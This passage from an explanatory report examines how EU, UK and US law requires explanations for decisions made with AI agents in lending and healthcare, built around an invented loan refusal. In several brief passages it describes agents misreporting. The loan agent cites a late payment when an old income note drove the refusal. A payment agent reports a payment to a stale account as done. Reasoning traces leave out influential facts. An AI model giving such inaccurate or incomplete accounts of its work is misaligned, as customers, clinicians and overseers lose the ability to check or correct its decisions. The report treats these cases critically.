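The article does not say how detailed the answer must be. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for an answer that enables consumers to challenge decisions effectively, which is close to the standard in Dun & Bradstreet. *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), a guide for businesses on the Austrian social ministry's website, adds that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

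Other parts of the Act are meant to produce the information needed for an explanation. High-risk systems must log events automatically (Article 12), come with instructions that help deployers interpret their output (Article 13), and allow people to oversee and override them (Article 14). Deployers must assign competent people to that oversight and keep the logs they control for at least six months (Article 26). None of these articles gives the customer a right to see the logs. Six months may also be too short, because a lender could delete the logs before a customer complains.

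### Whether Article 86 was postponed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and most of the duties for those systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

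Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. But the Omnibus did postpone Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, concludes that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect yet, because no system counts as high-risk.

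The slides are not binding and describe the proposal, which had a more flexible timetable than the final text. The final text still postpones Article 6, so the reasoning holds. A customer could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III and does not depend on Article 6. That argument looks weak because Article 6 also exempts some Annex III systems, but no court has ruled on it. For practical purposes, the right starts on 2 December 2027.

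Even then, it may not cover every agent. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use on that date only if the design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the final deadline is 2 August 2030. A lender that launches an agent in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Few agents stay the same for long, but it is unclear whether a new language model or rewritten instructions count as a significant change.

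The Omnibus did not amend the GDPR. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22, but it is not yet law. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the German security company usd expects agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027. Until then, Articles 15 and 22 and the two judgments are the main protection for people in the EU.

### The United Kingdom and California

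The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically in more situations, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic behind them.

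Regulations under California's consumer privacy law give businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, such as lending, housing, jobs or healthcare decisions, until 1 January 2027 to comply. Consumers will be able to ask why a business used the technology, how the technology processed their information, and how the business used the output. The business may withhold trade secrets. Much of the data that lenders hold falls outside the state law because a federal financial privacy law covers it, so loan customers might gain little.

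| Right | How automated the decision must be | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated, which can include a score that another company draws strongly on | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person decides | 2 August 2026 formally, 2 December 2027 in practice |
| UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | 5 February 2026 for the new articles |
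| California's regulations | The technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | 1 January 2027 |

The lender in the invented case refused the loan on 3 November 2026. On that date, a customer in the EU would have to rely on the GDPR, a customer in the UK could use the new articles, and a customer in California could not yet use the new right of access.

### Which step is the decision

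An agent's log can contain hundreds of steps, and these laws were not written with such logs in mind. In the loan case, the obvious candidate for the decision is entry 8, where the agent records the refusal. Reading the credit file or the income note is only preparation for that decision.

But a preparatory step can count as the decision if a later step depends on it heavily enough. Suppose the sub-agent had returned a rating of "high risk", and the main agent refused nearly everyone with that rating. By analogy with SCHUFA, the rating could be the decision the lender has to explain. The lender would then have to tell the customer why she was rated high risk, not just that it refuses high-risk applicants.

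A removal test can supply evidence on this legal question, though it is not itself a legal test. If the lender changes only the rating and the outcome nearly always changes too, the lender will find it hard to deny that the agent draws strongly on the rating.

Some steps are harder to classify because they decide a case without a formal refusal. An agent might close an application when the customer misses a message, or never show her a cheaper loan. The effect on her could be as serious as a refusal, but the log would have no entry labelled "decision". No EU court has said how Article 22 applies to such a chain of steps. It would be sensible for an organisation to identify and explain the point where the outcome was practically fixed.

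### When human approval is real

In joint guidelines in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A lender therefore cannot avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" on each refusal.

California's regulations have the most concrete definition of human review. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. An employee who sees only "Refuse: one late payment" would fail the second condition, because she would also need to see the income note, its date and the blank field on the application.

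The rate at which reviewers overrule the agent is a poor measure on its own, because a good agent will rarely need overruling. The lender would learn more by testing its reviewers on cases with known mistakes, just as it would test its letters on readers.

Real human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, and the customer may then lose her clearest right to an explanation even though the agent did most of the work. Article 86 should eventually fill this gap, but not before December 2027. Until then, SCHUFA offers some protection, because the court considered how heavily the lender relied on the score, not who signed the refusal. But the score in that case came from another company, and it is still unclear whether the same reasoning covers a recommendation from a lender's own agent to one of its employees.

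### Who has to answer

One company may develop the language model, another may build the agent, and the lender may run it. Under the GDPR, the lender is normally the controller because it chose to assess applications this way. A supplier that only follows the lender's instructions is a processor and must help the lender respond to customers. If the supplier also uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

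An outside company may also have to explain itself directly to the customer. If the agent buys a credit score through a tool call and relies heavily on it, the company that calculated the score is in the same position as SCHUFA. The customer could ask both that company and the lender for an explanation.

Under Article 86, she asks only the deployer, here the lender, for an explanation. The lender could also become the provider, the AI Act's term for the company responsible for a system's design. Under Article 25, this can happen if it uses a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose such as assessing creditworthiness. It would then also have to meet the provider's duties on logs and instructions.

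The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection authority, published a report on agentic AI in January 2026. It said that one of the new risks is the difficulty of working out who in the supply chain is a controller and who is a processor, and stressed that organisations remain responsible for the agents they use.

Secrecy makes automated decisions harder to explain. In Dun & Bradstreet, the company had the disputed information and could hand it to a court. But a lender that rents a model may never have had the raw reasoning trace or the model's internal numbers. No court has decided what such a lender must do if it cannot explain a decision without them. The lender is safer if its contract requires the supplier to provide complete logs, name the exact model version and keep that version available for reruns.

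### Whether memories are personal data

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person. The lender's record of the customer's income clearly qualifies, and a conclusion such as "low-income customer" very probably does too. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam answers were the candidate's personal data, so opinions and assessments can count.

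The customer can therefore ask for a copy of the agent's memories about her under Article 15, have inaccurate ones corrected under Article 16, and in some circumstances have them erased under Article 17. She would have these rights even if an employee had refused the loan without any help from the agent. Obtaining the income note and having it corrected may be more useful to her than an explanation of the decision's logic.

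Correcting a conclusion is harder than correcting a fact. A loan applicant can prove her income with a payslip, but the lender might maintain that "low-income" is a judgement, not a mistake. If the lender based that judgement on the old income figure, it should at least reconsider.

The reasoning trace includes the sentence "Her credit file shows one late payment", which is about her, so she has a good argument that she can ask for a copy of the trace. But some lenders hold only an encrypted version that they cannot read. No court has yet decided whether they must obtain a readable one for her.

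## Explanation duties in finance

A lender that uses an AI agent owes any customer it refuses the reasons for that decision. Its supervisor, the public authority that oversees it, also wants to know whether the lender understands and controls the agent in general. Binding law requires most of what customers can demand, but most of what supervisors have published about agents is guidance, which a lender can depart from without breaking the law.

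### The notice a United States lender must send

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. A lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms must send an adverse action notice with either the specific reasons or a statement that the applicant can ask for them. The lender must send the notice within 30 days after receiving all the information it normally considers.

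The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B and publishes an official commentary on it. The law protects lenders that follow the commentary in good faith, so the commentary carries more weight than ordinary guidance. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* says the notice must disclose the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". No rule sets the number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

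A lender cannot explain an adverse credit decision just by referring to its own standards. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the part of the regulation under which "internal standards or policies" and a failed credit score are not acceptable reasons. "You did not meet our lending policy" would therefore be unlawful as the only reason, and "our AI agent assessed your application as too risky" probably would be too.

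However, the required reasons can be very short. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". The lender could lawfully cite the loan customer's income in its notice without telling her that it had used an old figure.

An agent can also trigger the duty in a conversation. Suppose someone asks a bank's chat agent about a mortgage before applying. If the agent looks at her information and tells her what she could borrow, the bank can treat the exchange as an inquiry. But if the agent says the bank would not approve her because of a past bankruptcy, the CFPB treats this as refusing an application. The bank then owes her a notice even if no employee has seen the conversation, so it needs a way to find such replies in the agent's logs.

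### When the application is incomplete

The loan customer left the income field blank. Under Regulation B, a lender that has too little information to decide can refuse the application as incomplete or send a notice asking for what is missing. If the lender has enough information to decide anyway, it must give the real reasons for a refusal and cannot cite the missing information.

The agent filled the gap with the two-year-old note and made a decision. Without the note, the lender might have had to ask for her income, and she would have given the correct figure. The lender decided the application on other grounds, so it can no longer tell her that it refused her because the application was incomplete.

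### How a lender identifies the principal reasons

The CFPB's commentary distinguishes between two kinds of lending decision. In a credit scoring system, each factor earns points, and the lender can compare the applicant's points with those of other people. One accepted method uses applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark:

Shortfall for a factor = (average points those applicants earned for it) − (points this applicant earned for it)

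Suppose those applicants averaged 30 points for income, 40 for payment history and 20 for time at their address. An applicant who scored 18, 35 and 19 fell short by 12, 5 and 1, so her income is the first reason to disclose. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one that seems unrelated to repaying a loan, such as the age of her car.

Regulation B defines a judgmental system as anything other than a statistically sound credit scoring system. In a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to facts in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. An agent that reads a file and a lending policy probably counts as a judgmental system, although it is not a person and the commentary does not mention language models.

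Some lenders combine scoring with judgment. If the applicant fails the scoring stage, the reasons given for the refusal must come from the score. If she passes it and the lender then refuses her on judgment, they must come from the judgment. If her score falls in a grey area and the lender refuses her after reviewing her record, they must come from both. A lender whose agent calls a scoring program as a tool therefore needs a log that shows which stage she failed.

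The lender must also disclose any single factor that leads to automatic refusal. The late payment, which the loan agent gave as its reason, was not such a factor, because in the removal test the agent approved most of the applications that had the correct income and still contained the late payment. The best argument for the stated reason is that the agent's reasoning trace contains a policy that "asks for a clean payment record", which would have made the late payment the right reason to give if the agent had applied it strictly.

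An agent doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each factor, so the lender cannot use the CFPB's formula. A removal test is the closest substitute, but it differs slightly. The lender replaced the customer's recorded income with her real income, whereas the formula compares her with people who only just passed. To match the formula more closely, the lender could replace her facts one at a time with values typical of those people and see which change prevents the most refusals.

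### What the lender must add about a credit file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) imposes a separate duty. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender must tell the applicant if it based a refusal wholly or partly on information from outside its own files and the application. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit searches is one of them.

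The key factors explain an applicant's credit score, but the lender may have refused her for another reason. For example, her score might be low because she uses most of her credit card limit, while the lender refused her because of her income. The CFPB therefore says that a lender does not satisfy ECOA by listing the key factors or by stating that it used a credit report.

The source of a fact can change what the customer is told about it. In the loan case, the late payment came from a credit agency, so the FCRA covers it, but the income note came from the lender's own files. A customer who receives only the FCRA information might spend weeks checking an accurate credit file. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a similar problem with rental history, where a borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record. An agent that searches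 many sources should therefore log where each fact came from.

ECOA's notice rules apply only to lenders, but the FCRA's apply to anyone who takes adverse action because of a consumer report. A CFPB circular printed in the Federal Register (2024) lists employers, landlords and insurers as examples.

### Two withdrawn circulars and a new rule

In that circular, numbered 2023-03, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick reasons from a sample checklist if the list did not contain the real ones. The CFPB had already said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders who base decisions on complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, even if the technology makes this difficult.

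The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, though many articles on AI in lending still cite them as current. The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which remains in force. It requires the reasons to be specific and has no exception for systems that are hard to explain.

The CFPB did change Regulation B in 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, which took effect on 21 July:

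- The regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying is narrower.
- Lending programmes for disadvantaged groups face new restrictions.

None of these changes deals with the reasons given in a notice. Two organisations sued in October to overturn the changes, but Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reported in November that the amended rule was still in effect.

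The first change still matters to someone who receives a notice. According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice might accurately cite an applicant's employment record without showing her that this factor excludes one group far more often than another. She would need data on many applicants to see that, and under the amended regulation such data would no longer be enough to prove discrimination.

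### Two drafts for the refused loan

Here are the reasons the lender would give if it relied on the agent's stated reason:

> We have refused your application for $8,000. The principal reason is a late payment on your credit file.

And here are the reasons it would give after the removal test:

> We have refused your application for $8,000. The principal reason is that your income was too low for that amount. Your application did not state your income, so we used a figure of $2,100 a month, which we recorded on 21 October 2024. If that figure is wrong or out of date, you can send us a recent payslip and a member of staff will look at your application again.

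A complete notice would also need ECOA's standard statement on discrimination and the FCRA disclosures, including details about the credit agency and the customer's right to a free copy of her file. The lender should include the FCRA disclosures in both versions, because the agent read the credit file and the test could not rule out that the late payment had some effect.

The lender could defend the late-payment version. The agent opened the credit file, saw the late payment and wrote about it before refusing, so the late payment was arguably a factor "actually reviewed". But the notice has to contain the *principal* reasons. In the reruns, correcting the income prevented most of the refusals, while removing the late payment had no clear effect. A letter that mentions only the late payment would leave out income, the factor with the strongest evidence behind it, and could be inaccurate under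 Regulation B even though everything in it is true.

Neither the regulation nor the commentary mentions removal tests, so a court might prefer other evidence of what the agent considered. But once the lender has run the test, its own records contradict the late-payment letter, and the lender would have to explain why it sent the letter anyway.

The income version also has weaknesses. The lender has not tested whether the account history is another principal reason, and should do so before it sends the notice. A list of everything that might have mattered would hide the main reason, so the lender should not add the late payment just to be safe. A larger test could show whether the late payment belongs in the notice.

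Ready-made wording carries a similar risk. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces the regulation's ten sample forms, one of which has a checklist of common reasons. An agent asked to choose from that list could easily pick "unable to verify income", which sounds right for this case but would be false, because the log shows no attempt to verify her income.

The log also shows that the agent sent its refusal letter one second after recording its decision, although the law gave the lender up to 30 days. The lender should use some of that time to check the reasons before sending a letter. Running 100 reruns for every refusal may be impractical, but the lender could test a sample to find out how often the agent's stated reasons are accurate, and always test refusals that involve old memories.

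A safer design would limit the agent to collecting and checking the facts, and leave the decision to a conventional scoring system. The lender could then read the principal reasons from the points the system assigned. The lender would lose some of the flexibility that makes an agent attractive, and would still have to make sure the agent passed on the right income.

### Laws that give the customer more

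From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require more than the federal notice does. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose that they used AI in a decision, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state has since adopted detailed rules, which *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports extend beyond new loans to loan servicing and debt collection.

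The European Union's Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which member states have to write into their own laws, was due to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether a person can repay, using relevant and accurate information about the person's income, expenses and other finances, and to verify this information appropriately. A two-year-old figure from a chat would be hard to defend under this standard. Lenders also may not use sensitive data such as health records, or information from social networks.

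If the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, the customer can ask for human intervention. This gives her three things:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
- a chance to give her own point of view
- a review of the assessment and the decision.

When a lender refuses an application, it must tell the applicant without delay, say if the assessment was automated, and explain how to contest it. If the refusal is based on a credit database, the lender must also tell the applicant the result of the search, which database it used and which categories of data it considered.

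The word "involves" makes these rights broader than those under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the customer keeps them even if an employee has genuinely reviewed the agent's recommendation. For consumer loans, the directive therefore fills much of the gap until the AI Act's own right to an explanation takes practical effect in December 2027. The invented refusal is dated 3 November 2026, 17 days before the directive applies.

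The AI Act lists two uses of AI in finance as high-risk. One is assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Car and home insurance, loans to companies, payments and investment advice are not on the list, so an agent that manages someone's savings could cause a large loss without counting as high-risk under these entries.

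These laws differ in whether they would reveal the old income figure to the loan customer.

| Law | What the lender must tell the customer | Would she learn about the $2,100? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal reasons | Not necessarily, because "income" may be enough |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | That it used an outside source, plus details of any credit score | No, because the note is in the lender's own files |
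| Colorado's law, from 2027 | That it used AI, and all the data the AI used to refuse her | Yes |
| EU consumer credit directive | An explanation of the assessment, if she asks | Probably |

All four are binding, either directly or through national law. None prevents a lender from telling the customer more, so the lender in the invented case can include the figure wherever the customer lives.

### What supervisors of United States banks expect

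From 2011 to 2026, the main guidance on how banks should manage their models was a document known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. In it, regulators told banks to test their models, have independent staff challenge them and monitor their results. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as *SR 26-2* (2026), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it as a bulletin.

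The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving." It still covers conventional credit-scoring models, so if an agent consults one before refusing a loan, the guidance applies to the model but not to the agent. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

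The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agents are still subject to the risk-management expectations that apply to banks in general. In October 2026, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that the regulators were asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the regulators declined to comment.

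The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with its *Super Intelligence* (2026) bulletin and an accompanying framework for examiners. (Since an executive order in October, federal agencies have used "super intelligence" for what they previously called AI. Their definition also includes the technology's promise and potential.) The OCC (2026) says examiners should judge risk by the possible consequences, not by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

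The framework's illustrative method sorts uses of AI into four tiers, partly by explainability. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that explainability includes whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. Real-time credit decisions are in the top tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the one below. A bank could therefore have to show an examiner how it arrived at the reasons it gave a loan customer.

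Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) also points out that human reviewers need enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene, and that a single test before launch may not be enough for a system that changes with each model update or new prompt. For example, the results of a removal test from last spring may no longer apply to this autumn's refusals.

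National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions. These records also help when a mistake affects more than one person. The framework suggests that after a failure a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each, and have someone independent check the remedy. In the loan case, an examiner might ask how many other applications the agent had decided using old income notes.

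The framework is guidance for examiners and creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework covers only the banks the OCC supervises. State supervisors have released an AI framework for their own examiners, according to Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026).

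### Securities firms and other countries

In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers in the United States, warned that agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority the user meant to give them. It also warned that long chains of reasoning could make agents' results hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms track agents' actions and decide where a person must be involved. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping bind its members whatever technology they use.

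The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones. The most relevant is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to communicate in a way customers can understand. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, has published principles on model risk that cover AI models. They apply mainly to banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements.

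| Document | Does it cover agents? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | No | Guidance |
| OCC examiner framework | Yes | Guidance for examiners |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Yes | Guidance on how to apply binding rules |
| UK Consumer Duty | Not by name, but it applies to whatever a firm uses | Binding |
| UK principles on model risk | Not by name, but they cover AI models | Supervisory expectations |
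| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk | Yes | Proposed in November 2025 |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Not by name, but it covers AI models | Supervisory expectations from 1 May 2027 |

Most of these documents ask firms to understand their models in proportion to the risk. In *Managing explanations*, a September 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues question whether firms can do this with the most complex AI. They point out that the available explanation techniques can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest that supervisors might accept less explainable models that perform better if firms have other safeguards and manage the risks.

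That trade-off is reasonable for a supervisor, who cares about the results of thousands of loans and can ask for closer monitoring or limits on a model's use. It does not work for the customer's notice, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons for each refusal, however well the system predicts repayment on average. A lender could therefore satisfy its examiners that an agent is under control and still be unable to use it lawfully to refuse loans.

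### When the agent acts for the customer

An agent that makes payments may work for the customer rather than the bank. Suppose a software company's agent has access to a woman's bank account, and she tells it to pay a plumber's invoice for $640. The invoice gives a new account number, but the agent uses the one it saved from last year's payment. It then reports, "I've paid the plumber's invoice."

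An account based on the log would be more useful:

> The agent sent $640 to the account ending 2093, which it had saved last year, but the invoice lists an account ending 4471. Your bank accepted the payment, but we cannot confirm that the plumber received it. We recommend contacting your bank now to ask whether it can recall the money.

It would have been better still to show her the two account numbers before the payment, when she could have chosen the right one.

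She will not receive an adverse action notice, because nobody refused her credit. In the United States, Regulation E, a different set of binding rules, covers electronic payments from consumers' accounts. If she reports an error, her bank must investigate. If it decides there was no error, it must explain its findings in writing and tell her that she can ask for the documents it relied on.

This explanation may not help her much. The bank can see that it was instructed to pay the account ending 2093 and did so, but not that the number came from an old memory, because the software company holds the agent's log. Regulation E also generally treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave someone the means to make it and had not told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The rule was written with people in mind, and it is unclear how it applies when an agent she authorised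 pays the wrong account.

Members of the United States Congress have raised concerns about reports of outside agents taking unauthorised actions in consumers' bank accounts, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. Until the rules are clearer, the woman's best evidence is a record of what she asked for, what the agent read and which account it paid. Before she connects an agent to her bank account, she should check that its supplier keeps such a record and will give her a copy.

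## Explanation duties in healthcare

In healthcare, the rules depend on who reads the explanation, and there is no single equivalent of the lender's adverse action notice. A clinician who gets a recommendation from an AI agent should be able to check it. A person whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment usually has a right to a specific reason. A patient who receives a message from an agent may only have a right to know that AI wrote it.

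### What a clinician must be able to check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, exempts some software for health professionals. The agency explains how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it revised in January. According to the full text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, software has to meet four conditions:

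1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations, without replacing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

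A developer can avoid device regulation under the fourth condition by explaining the product well enough. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the product's purpose, its inputs, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and anything unknown, such as a missing or corrupted record. These recommendations are not binding, and developers may satisfy the Act another way, but the FDA makes no exception for complex or secret methods.

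Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth condition applies. One program suggests treatments for kidney failure. It meets the condition because it names the practice guidelines it uses, shows how the patient's data match their criteria, and points out missing information. Another program suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it fails the condition because the doctor cannot see which facts it took from the patient's record or which ones influenced its advice. The doctor also lacks details about the training and test data. A large set of cases may be good evidence about the program in general, but it does not help the doctor check the advice for one patient.

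The FDA also treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device, however good its explanations are, because users don't have time to review them. People under time pressure are also more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical. The FDA's examples give some idea, since it treats a prediction of heart trouble in the next 24 hours more strictly than a prediction of future risk in general.

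The guidance is more lenient about software that offers only one option. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A doctor who sees a single recommendation cannot compare it with alternatives, so she depends more on the explanation.

### Whether a reasoning trace could be the basis

The guidance does not mention reasoning traces, though an agent's trace seems to provide a basis for its recommendation. Suppose an agent recommends an antibiotic, and its trace cites the patient's symptoms and a recent hospital stay. The doctor can judge whether this reasoning is good without knowing whether it caused the recommendation, as with the textbook argument for a diagnosis. If the fourth condition only requires that a doctor can check the recommendation, an unfaithful trace might satisfy it.

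The mammogram example suggests a stricter reading. One of the FDA's objections was that the doctor could not see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations", that is, what caused them. A trace may omit such a variable, as the experiments with planted hints showed. If the agent avoided penicillin because of an old, mistaken allergy note, and the trace did not mention the note, the doctor would not know to correct it.

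A trace also contains nothing about validation or training data, and a hospital that rents a general-purpose model may be unable to get details of either. Long traces are another problem because the FDA wants developers to avoid information overload and put the most important facts first.

A trace alone is therefore unlikely to qualify as the basis. A developer would have a better case with a short display of the guideline and its date, the patient facts the agent looked up, the source of each fact, and any record it failed to open. The action log can supply most of this. An agent that orders the antibiotic itself would probably fail the third condition whatever it displayed, because it would be replacing the doctor's judgement.

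### Software for patients

The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers is a device under the guidance, however well it explains them. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

This follows from the wording of the Act, but there is also a practical reason for it. A doctor can use her training to decide whether a guideline fits the patient, while most patients would have to trust the software. Device status does not ban a product, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software. Covington notes that the 2026 revision still covers only tools for professionals, so developers of patient-facing agents must rely on the agency's older policies.

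In 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles. Under these principles, developers should consider who needs information and why, what to tell them, and where, when and how to tell them. The audience can include patients as well as clinicians. The information should cover the device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available", so a developer can follow the principles without being able to explain every individual result.

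The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which is binding, has no exemption like the American one. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, so an independent body must assess it. The instructions must be in terms the intended user can readily understand, but they describe the product, not the reasons for one patient's result. Article 86 of the AI Act would not necessarily require that explanation either, because it covers the uses listed in Annex III, and most diagnostic devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act.

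### The end of a federal label for predictive tools

Hospitals in the United States have also had a separate source of information about some of the AI in their record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-record software, and from January 2025 its HTI-1 rule required certified products that supplied a predictive tool, such as a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital, to make 31 "source attributes" (details about the tool) available.

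Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* reports that the attributes fell into nine categories and had to be directly available to users. They covered who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the result to a nutrition label.

ONC has now abolished the label. It published the final version of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October, and the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the rule removes both the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ONC kept this cut but dropped many of the others it had proposed.

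*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a Nonalgorithmic blog post on the rule, gives ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and ONC considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for anti-discrimination law. Nonalgorithmic accepts the first point but replies that the label's main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety. These staff could ask for the label before a tool went into use and later compare the developer's claims with the results.

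Most of the public comments opposed the removal. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI themselves. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, though it's unclear whether that would include new transparency requirements.

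Both sides have a point, but individual patients lose less than the dispute suggests. The label described a tool in general and could not show why it had flagged a particular patient. Developers who want to stay outside device regulation also have a reason to keep disclosing much of the same information, because the FDA asks for it under its fourth condition. Nonalgorithmic overlooks this incentive when it argues that the anti-discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for many of these tools.

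Hospitals can no longer demand a standard document from every certified developer. They can still ask for the same facts in their contracts. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) suggests this by advising them to review their agreements. A small clinic may have more trouble getting such terms than a large hospital.

### Reasons for refused coverage

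The FDA's test for clinical advice does not normally apply to an insurer's software, because the software helps decide who pays for care, but other rules require insurers to give reasons. Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get approval before a treatment or scan for the insurer to pay for it. Since January 2026, the federal rule CMS-0057-F has required Medicare Advantage plans, Medicaid programmes and plans sold on the federal insurance exchange to give the doctor a specific reason when they refuse a request. The rule does not cover requests for drugs.

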